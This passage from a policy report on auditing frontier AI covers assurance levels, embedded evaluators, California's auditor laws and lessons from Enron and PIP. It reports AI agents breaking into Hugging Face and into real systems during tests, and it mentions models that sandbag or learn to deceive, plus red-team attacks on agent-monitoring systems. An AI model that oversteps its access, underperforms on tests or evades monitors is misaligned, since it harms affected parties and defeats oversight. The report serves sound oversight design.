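Evaluators already get some of the access listed in the middle rows. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Because written reasoning can leave things out, an evaluator may also want to look inside the model. But although training produces a model's parameters, nobody can reliably work backwards from them to what the developer rewarded.

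Interviews matter because documents describe how a company is supposed to work, which may not be how it works in practice. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. For example, an employee can mention a cancelled experiment whose records an evaluator would not otherwise have known to request.

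The order is approximate, because a developer can let evaluators work in its offices for months and still withhold the model's design, as Anthropic does with METR.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each requiring deeper access than the last. With black-box access, auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs. With gray-box access they also see some of its internals, and with white-box access they see all of them. The costs below are the paper's estimates, given "with very high uncertainty".

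| Level | Time and cost | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Deception they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system: black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; visible reasoning; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model | Any deliberate concealment, including hidden systems and training runs |
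| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training data and logs; computing records; safety cases; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
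| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus the chips and data centres, through tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and compare the company's documents with its stated policies. They can find glaring problems, but they may miss a capability that takes unusual effort to bring out. They can honestly report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence of a particular danger, but they can say little about the rest of the company.

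AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's evaluations, search for sandbagging, and read the records of release decisions. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting of favourable results, but they might not detect deliberate fraud.

Auditors at AAL-3 try to account for all the company's computing power, because an undisclosed training run has to use computing time that the records don't explain. Suppose Heron's developer owns 100,000 chips, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and its records explain 95% of those hours. The unexplained 5% comes to 3.6 million chip-hours over 30 days, enough for a substantial training run. The gap could also come from broken chips and bad bookkeeping, so the auditors would need much better records to rule out a hidden model.

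AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as rival governments checking each other's compliance with an agreement. Several teams with no shared dependencies would audit the same company, and some would dismantle sample chips to look for tampering.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and expected it to become practical in early to mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. They thought large investments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but marked both dates as uncertain.

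The levels measure confidence in a finding, whatever the finding is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Customers may well assume that a higher level means a safer product, so a certificate that quotes an AAL should also state the finding.

### Is the deployed model the one that was tested?

This question helps show how the levels differ. Customers might get a different Heron from the one tested because of fraud, but an innocent mistake is probably more likely, such as an engineer loosening a filter the week after the tests.

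At AAL-1, the auditors test Heron through a connection the developer sets up, and the developer tells them that customers get the same version. The auditors can do little to check this, so they can only report it as the developer's claim.

At AAL-2, the auditors compare the two models' statistical signatures. Suppose they ask each model 400 times to name a colour, and the tested model answers "blue" 40% of the time. If the deployed model would answer "blue" 50% of the time, the comparison would detect the difference about four times out of five, and a few dozen such questions would make a swap very hard to miss. A light retraining that affected only Heron's answers about viruses might not show up in a question about colours, so the auditors should also include questions on the dangerous subjects. They should run some of the checks from ordinary customer accounts too, in case the developer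 sends traffic from known auditors to the approved version. Their conclusion that the deployed model is the tested one applies only to the services they sampled, on the days they sampled them.

At AAL-3, auditors can inspect the model files on the developer's servers, and automated monitoring checks for changes. If an engineer loosens a filter, the certificate automatically becomes invalid. The certificate therefore provides continuing assurance, as long as nobody has interfered with the monitoring.

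AAL-4 is designed to let auditors reach a positive conclusion even if the developer has been trying to fool them. The chips would produce a cryptographic record of the model they are running, which the developer could not alter without leaving traces. A new kind of attack on the chips or the cryptography could still defeat this check.

AAL-2 would probably be enough for a company that wants Heron to summarise its meetings, because that level catches careless mistakes. A government that suspects the developer of keeping a second, less restricted Heron for favoured customers would need more assurance.

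### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

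Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic said the account did not match all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

By early December the two companies had announced these arrangements:

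| Company and evaluator | Task and access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six staff with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR, subject to narrowly defined redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August risk report | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval |
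| Anthropic: Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations and adversarial testing; terms at an early stage | More limited rights than METR's |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six staff for four months; training data, logs and intermediate versions of agreed models | Apollo Research, after redactions |
| OpenAI: METR | Search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR, after redactions |
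| OpenAI: Transluce, a non-profit research lab | Six weeks from early December; review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce, after redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings | Analysis of models during training | Goodfire, though its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the original promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they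 would with a colleague who works on alignment.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research may speak only to approved employees, and if anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

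Under an unusual rule in the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo Research may not publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal. The rule protects readers from office gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over how much its employees' warnings count as evidence.

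As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is a bigger gap for certification, because those commitments are the nearest thing to a standard that frontier developers have. Transluce plans a second assessment in early 2027 that would fill part of the gap by covering how test results affect release decisions.

METR's work at Anthropic looks like AAL-2 with the continuous auditor presence of an AAL-3 audit. It cannot be AAL-3, because auditors at that level may examine anything, including the architecture. OpenAI's assessors see many of the documents that AAL-2 requires, but each looks at only one subject. These four narrow assessments don't amount to an AAL-2 audit of the company unless a lead auditor combines them and takes responsibility for the overall conclusion, and OpenAI has not announced a lead auditor.

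### Six days after Hugging Face

OpenAI had already given outsiders unusually deep access once, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, went to OpenAI to investigate and published their findings in August.

The investigators had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, so its harsh tone calls for some caution, but its main evidence about the investigation comes from the investigators. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that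 the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The three investigators had at most 18 working days between them during their six days on site, far too little time to read everything they had permission to see. Apollo Research's six people will have roughly 500 working days between them if they work full time for four months.

After an incident, investigators have the advantage of knowing what to look for. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes to examine the transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. This can explain a known failure better than months of general testing. But an investigation came too late to protect Hugging Face, and it reveals nothing about models that misbehaved without anyone noticing.

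Shorter visits can also work if the task is narrow. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and that a METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

### Why developers hold back, and what might reassure them

Developers worry most about trade secrets. An evaluator may soon work for a competitor, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding its models' architecture. But commercially valuable information is often what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. For instance, a new training method may be both a company's main advantage and the reason its model learned to deceive.

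One proposal is to bar evaluators from working at two labs at once. This seems reasonable for individuals, but applied to whole organisations it would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other evaluators could take its place. METR already keeps its embedded team's work at Anthropic separate from the rest of its staff, including colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Merging companies use a similar method, in which a "clean team" sees a rival's confidential records but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them.

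A second proposal in the talks was for lab employees to watch embedded evaluators at work. That might prevent leaks, but it would damage the audit. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer cannot observe, because a company that knows the tests can train its next model to pass them. Few employees would also be willing to criticise their manager in an interview while a colleague took notes.

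Security is a better reason for caution, because every outsider with access to a model is another person a thief could bribe or hack. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in the first and probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the second. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The usual precaution is to have evaluators work on the developer's premises or on its monitored laptops, so they can test a model without being able to copy it.

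Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, may eventually let evaluators test a model without either they or the developer revealing secrets to the other. The evaluator's questions and the developer's model would go into the enclave, and only the agreed results would come out. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with PySyft, a software framework from OpenMined, but only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

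Delay is the third concern. Companies have presented outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down, so an audit that delays a launch defeats part of the purpose for them. Answering auditors' questions also takes time from the engineers preparing the release. Continuous presence should help, because evaluators who already know the company's systems need less explained to them just before a release. For disputes over access, Brundage and colleagues recommend rapid escalation and an independent mediator. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce provides for escalation but not for a mediator. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of management but is still not a party outside OpenAI.

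Developers will still refuse some requests for access. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as the standards for financial audits allow. If Heron's developer won't show its training records and gives no good reason, the certifier should assume that the records would have hurt the developer's case. If the developer has a good reason, the certifier should leave claims about training out of the certificate.

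### Access that a developer can take back

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, whereas an AI developer can decline to renew an evaluator's contract. The developer may also be able to narrow the evaluator's access long before the contract expires. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but it acknowledges that OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

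A developer may interrupt access for good reasons. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing after its models broke into real computer systems during tests, then resumed it with new controls. Even a sensible pause like this would have left a certifier that depended on those tests with no evidence about new models until testing resumed, and no way to insist on any.

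The possibility of losing access can also make evaluators less frank. An evaluator who wants to see the next model has a reason to describe a serious flaw as an area for improvement, even if nobody threatens to withdraw access. Readers of the report cannot know what an earlier draft contained.

METR's record is the best evidence that evaluators can resist this pressure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the overall argument and thought a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any outside evaluator.

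A less famous evaluator might feel less secure. Journalists would notice if Anthropic dropped METR, but few would notice if it stopped working with a small firm. Anthropic's three access tiers add to the pressure, because evaluators in the first tier need approval to publish, and Anthropic decides whether to promote them to the second, where they don't. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work, which is reasonable, but during that time they also learn what kinds of reports Anthropic prefers.

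Employees may become less candid too. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to outside assessors. Whoever is right, employees who have heard about the dismissals will probably hesitate to tell an assessor something unwelcome.

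Evaluators have responded by negotiating for the right to disclose the restrictions placed on them. Transluce will publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. These rights make it harder for a developer to quietly restrict an assessment and then advertise it as thorough, though they don't let the evaluator see anything more.

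Heron's certifier could go further and make continued access a condition of the certificate. The contract would guarantee access until the certificate expires, let the certifier announce any withdrawal, and suspend the certificate if the developer cut off access without a security reason. The developer could still end the evaluators' access, but it would have to tell its customers that Heron was no longer certified.

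## Who may certify, and who checks the certifiers

Heron's certifier needs enough skill to find what the developer missed and enough independence to report it. A kettle buyer can expect both from a testing laboratory, but in frontier AI the two conflict, because people learn to evaluate the most capable models mainly by working with the companies that make them.

### Competence against independence

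An organisation that has never worked inside a frontier developer is clearly independent, but it would probably miss a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests. Experience inside several developers teaches a certifier where to look, but the certifier then depends on those developers to invite it back. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reported.

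An evaluator can depend on a company without receiving a fee from it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of a company's models), which OpenAI provided free, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little sign that the free credits influenced them. But an evaluator that can't afford such credits can investigate only as far as the company under investigation is willing to fund.

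Paying a certifier the same fee for a pass and a fail removes only part of its financial incentive to pass the system. Suppose Heron's certifier earns $1 million a year from the developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If refusing to sign makes the developer 50 percentage points more likely to switch to another firm, an honest refusal costs the certifier $2 million on average.

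### California's two tiers

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets them apply for the higher status of independent verification organisation (IVO). Mondaq describes California as the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor. The state's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes.

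| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | IVO (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the status | Anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" audit | Nobody; auditors may apply |
| What the applicant supplies | Contact details, services, credentials and working methods | Evidence of competence, and the tests and metrics it proposes to use |
| Payment by the audited company | Reasonable compensation | Market rates, which may not depend on the result |
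| Reports | One for each audit, to the audited company | One a year on methods, governance and funding, to the agency and the legislature |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of status |
| Deadline in the statute | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an audit of whether Heron's developer had done so would probably count. A private test of Heron's hacking capabilities might not count, in which case the evaluator would not have to register.

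Registration involves little checking in advance. Under the statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an applicant describes its services in up to 500 words and submits a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law requires every audit team to have the necessary expertise, but it doesn't provide for an examination or routine inspections. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint. It must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but customers will see the registration number far more often than the statement because auditors must print the number on all their advertising.

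The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor may not take a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It may not audit its own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. People working on the audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part. An earlier draft would have extended this ban to 12 months after the audit, but the final text lets them join the client as soon as the audit ends. A year's wait would have been a real burden in such a small field, but it would also have made auditors less likely to use an audit to win a job with the client.

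Each audit report must cover the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, any measures that would fix the deficiencies, and whether the client followed its own safety rules. The auditor must also describe the audit's limitations, including gaps in access, so it would have to disclose if Heron's developer withheld its training records. However, the auditor delivers the report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. The auditor must keep its records for ten years, which would at least help a later investigator find a failed audit that the developer had concealed.

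SB 813 covers competence in more detail. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must write criteria for IVOs and consider at least their technical staff, ability to assess risks, handling of conflicts and independence from clients. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO on grounds that include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

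According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for AI systems. The final law leaves out the commission, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and metrics. California will therefore assess certifiers before it has a common standard for them to use, and two IVOs could judge Heron by quite different tests.

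BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for an IVO. Software companies have an interest in lighter rules, but this criticism fits the enacted text, which lists matters to consider and does not require, for example, a minimum number of completed evaluations. The agency could still add such a requirement. BSA also argued that lawmakers should decide where verification is necessary before they regulate the organisations that might do it. The EU's experience suggests otherwise, because it followed that order and a shortage of assessors helped to delay its rules.

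### What the governor's order changed

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought the deadlines forward in Executive Order N-9-26. The agency must now publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins on 1 January 2029, so if the registry opens on time, clients can lawfully choose registered or unregistered auditors for 13 months.

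The state also has to pay for the scheme. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The law allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of administration. If 100 auditors registered, each would have to pay $50,000 a year to cover even the lower estimate, which is a lot for a small non-profit.

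Under the order, a group of experts was also to consider making frontier developers host an IVO in their labs and have their safety frameworks and risk assessments verified under standards that an IVO considers adequate, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", dated 16 November, proposes mandatory state standards, which licensed IVOs would turn into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The IVOs would assess developers continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

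These proposals would fill the largest gaps in the September laws. Developers would have to undergo audits, IVOs would work from a common standard, and someone other than the client would learn of a failed audit. But an IVO that writes its own test procedures can still make them easy, and developers that choose their IVO can look for the one with the easiest tests. The experts recommended that the state consider assigning auditors itself and have the power to revoke the licence of an IVO that lacks independence or expertise.

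Another recommendation is to add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project. This could work once audits are compulsory, but while they are voluntary, only the companies that choose to be audited would pay it.

None of this is binding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The statement CalMatters quotes mentions incident reporting and shutdown powers but not auditor licensing, so licensing may take longer.

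### Illinois requires the audits first

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, but it contains only a short standard for who may conduct the audits and creates no body to license auditors.

A compulsory audit gives new firms a reason to enter the market, which California's laws barely do. But without a licensing body, the developer is the first to decide whether its auditor qualifies, and a developer that regards the audit as a formality will probably look for the cheapest firm that arguably qualifies. Illinois could reduce this risk at little cost by accepting California's IVO designation as proof of competence. The timing would be tight, because if California publishes its criteria on 1 May 2027, applicants and officials will have eight months to complete the first designations before 2028.

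### Who could do the work

Until 2029, California law lets anyone offer to audit Heron. After that, the likely candidates are accounting firms, evaluation laboratories, and the testing and standards organisations that already certify other products.

Accounting firms have the staff to examine a large company, long experience of gathering evidence from reluctant clients, and a regulator that can take away their licences. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence, report contents and team expertise. Those standards demand competence, but the California Board of Accountancy, which would investigate a complaint, has no obvious way to judge whether an accountant understood a test for sandbagging. Large accounting firms also sell advice on adopting AI, so they would need to show that the developer they audit is not a business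 partner.

Laboratories such as METR and Apollo Research have the technical skill but few staff. The rule against auditing one's own work could exclude them from the jobs they are best suited to. If METR designed one of the tests in Heron's safety case, it could not later audit that part of the case. A developer could disqualify a strict evaluator, deliberately or not, by hiring it early as an adviser.

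Testing and standards organisations such as BSI are used to issuing certificates and being inspected by accreditors. They know management systems well, but they know much less about frontier models. An organisation that both writes standards and sells certification also benefits if many customers can pass.

The most practical arrangement is probably for an accounting or certification firm with many other clients to lead the audit and sign the certificate, and to hire evaluation laboratories for the technical work. Such a firm could afford to lose Heron's developer as a customer. But it would have to understand the laboratories' results well enough to challenge them, and the laboratories would still need the developer's goodwill for their other projects. The contract should let a laboratory publish a dissent if the lead firm overrules it.

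### Trying three auditors

Even competent and honest auditors can produce misleading certificates if a developer is allowed to keep trying auditors until one passes its system. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 AI systems were unsafe. The tests failed 70% of the unsafe systems and 10% of the safe ones, so 3.6% of the certified systems were unsafe.

Now suppose a developer whose system fails may go to a second auditor, and then a third, and publish any pass. All three auditors are equally good and their mistakes are unrelated. An unsafe system fails all three with probability

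0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

so 65.7% of the unsafe systems, or about 66, get a certificate from somebody. A safe system fails all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so about 899 of the 900 safe systems pass. The chance that a certified system is unsafe is then

65.7 / (65.7 + 899.1) ≈ 6.8%

The risk has nearly doubled although every auditor did the job properly. The extra risk comes from the systems that failed at least once:

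| The system first passed with | Unsafe systems | Safe systems | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first auditor | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| The second auditor | 21 | 81 | 20.6% |
| The third auditor | 14.7 | 8.1 | 64.5% |
| Any of the three | 65.7 | 899.1 | 6.8% |

A customer who knew that Heron had failed twice before passing should conclude that it is more likely unsafe than safe, but the certificate looks the same as one earned at the first attempt.

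The calculation assumes that the developer changes nothing between audits. If the developer fixes the fault that the first auditor found, the second audit is a fair test of a different system. The effect also shrinks if the auditors share blind spots. If all three make exactly the same mistakes, trying another auditor leaves the risk at 3.6%.

One remedy is for developers to enter every audit in a public register before it starts. The register would later show whether the audit ended in a pass, a failure or early termination. American listed companies already have to report a change of auditor within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. California could do something similar by requiring IVOs to add a list of engagements to the annual report they already have to submit. Developers could still avoid disclosure by asking several firms for an informal "readiness review" and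 formally hiring the most encouraging one, so the register should cover any paid assessment of the same model.

Having a third party assign auditors addresses this problem more directly, because a developer that can't choose its auditor gains nothing by comparing auditors. Developers could reasonably object to an auditor with ties to a competitor, so the third party could let the developer strike one name from a shortlist, or reject any auditor for a stated conflict.

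With pooled fees, developers pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing, and the fund pays the auditors. In the earlier example, Heron's certifier would no longer lose $2 million by refusing to sign. The fund's managers would need protection from its largest contributors, who could otherwise threaten to leave.

Good evidence for these remedies comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the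 factories reduced their emissions. But Gujarat already had a regulator and compulsory audits. A technician can also remeasure a chimney's emissions in an afternoon, whereas repeating an evaluation of a frontier model takes weeks, and a different result wouldn't necessarily show that the first auditor had been careless.

### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts in separate partnerships, and Andersen had approved its accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for other services, including consulting.

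Enron provided only about half of one per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole could easily have afforded to lose it. The Houston partners handling the account had much more at stake. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts, objected to Enron's accounting methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the account. Andersen's staff later shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm.

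The accounting profession already checked its large firms by having them review one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a clean opinion around the time of Enron's bankruptcy. In 2002, Congress replaced this arrangement for audits of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Firms must register with the PCAOB to audit listed companies. It inspects the largest every year and the others at least every three years, and it can fine or bar them. The same law prohibited auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to audit clients, and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

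The Andersen case shows why it is unsafe to assume that an AI auditor with many clients is safe from pressure by any one of them. Heron's certifier should also make sure that the people who decide whether to sign do not earn more by keeping the account. A valuable reputation does not guarantee honest work either, since Andersen had one of the best in its profession.

A PCAOB for AI might not work as well, because its inspectors would lack rules as detailed as the accounting rules that financial auditors had to apply. Those rules let an inspector show that an audit had broken them. Even so, PCAOB inspectors found in 2023 that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The figure for all audits is probably lower, since the PCAOB selects some audits because they look risky, but inspection clearly does not eliminate bad work.

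### The breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women received PIP implants. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that certified PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the company eight times, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French health officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010.

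TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that it had done what the law required. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test implants or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. PIP's invoices would have been a useful check, because the company bought far too little medical-grade gel for the number of implants it sold.

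The EU changed the rules before that judgment. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years and tightened the supervision of notified bodies. The current medical device regulation, from 2017, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years and the testing of samples.

An AI developer could deceive a certifier in much the same way, by substituting a safer version of Heron during the tests. The remedies are also similar, since testing Heron from ordinary customer accounts works like a surprise visit, and accounting for how the developer uses its computing power is much like comparing PIP's invoices with its sales.

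The PIP case is less informative about honest uncertainty. The company's implants violated a clear specification, and a chemist could have proved it by testing one implant. An AI certifier can test the right model and still fail to elicit a dangerous capability, and surprise visits do not help with that. Because PIP committed deliberate fraud, the case also can't show how often certifiers miss ordinary mistakes.

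### An auditor of auditors before there is a regulator

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", a private accreditor that would oversee frontier AI auditors as the PCAOB oversees auditors in finance. It could be set up fairly soon, because auditors can accept its authority by contract. They would agree to open their files to it, follow common independence rules and stop using its mark if they lost their accreditation.

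Such a body could run the public register of engagements, assign auditors and manage the pooled fees without legal powers. It could also measure competence directly, which neither of California's laws does, by testing applicants on models with planted flaws. An evaluator that missed most of the flaws would lose its accreditation for that kind of test but could keep it for others.

The accreditor would have to inspect more thoroughly than its counterparts in larger industries. Suppose it repeats one audit in ten, chosen at random, to catch careless work. A firm that conducts 50 audits a year would almost certainly have at least one repeated, but a frontier evaluator that conducts three would have only a 27% chance. Because there are so few audits, the accreditor should examine all of them, at least on paper, and repeat the most important tests.

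An accreditor's funding would create the same conflict of interest as the auditors' own. If its fees come from six auditors, expelling one would cost it a sixth of its budget and remove a sixth of the world's capacity to evaluate frontier models, perhaps just before a major release. Finance has had a milder version of this problem since Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. Penalties short of expulsion would help, such as a fine, a narrower scope of accreditation or a public correction. Foundations or governments could also make the accreditor less dependent on the auditors it inspects by funding it several years in advance.

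Inspectors would also be hard to find, because most people who can judge METR's work are employed by METR, similar organisations or the developers. Deloitte's friendly review of Andersen is a reason not to leave inspections to competitors alone. Academics and staff on loan from government institutes could form the majority of each inspection team, with one specialist from another laboratory to explain the methods.

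A voluntary accreditor can't make Heron's developer hire an accredited auditor, or show that auditor anything the developer would rather hide. An expelled auditor could keep working without accreditation, whereas an accounting firm that the PCAOB bars must stop auditing listed companies. Private accreditation therefore depends on customers who insist on it. Its main immediate benefit is that customers would know which certificates to question.

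California could also use the accreditor's work. SB 813 requires the agency to consider existing standards and best practices when it writes its criteria, and to align those criteria with professional auditing rules where feasible. If a private accreditor had published its inspection results and the scores from its planted-flaw tests by May 2027, the agency could use them to set the objective minimum qualifications that the law lacks. The agency should still inspect the auditors itself before designating them, because a private accreditor that needed members may have admitted some too easily.

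## Government testing without the power to block a release

Governments already employ some of the people best qualified to check a certifier's work. The American and British testing centres test models before release, don't depend on developers' fees, and can use classified knowledge that private evaluators lack. But neither centre can stop a release. If testers at either one find something alarming in Heron, they can tell the developer, and the developer decides what to do.

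### From agreement to release

In the United States, a government test of Heron would start with a voluntary agreement between its developer and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, mentions evaluations before deployment and other research.

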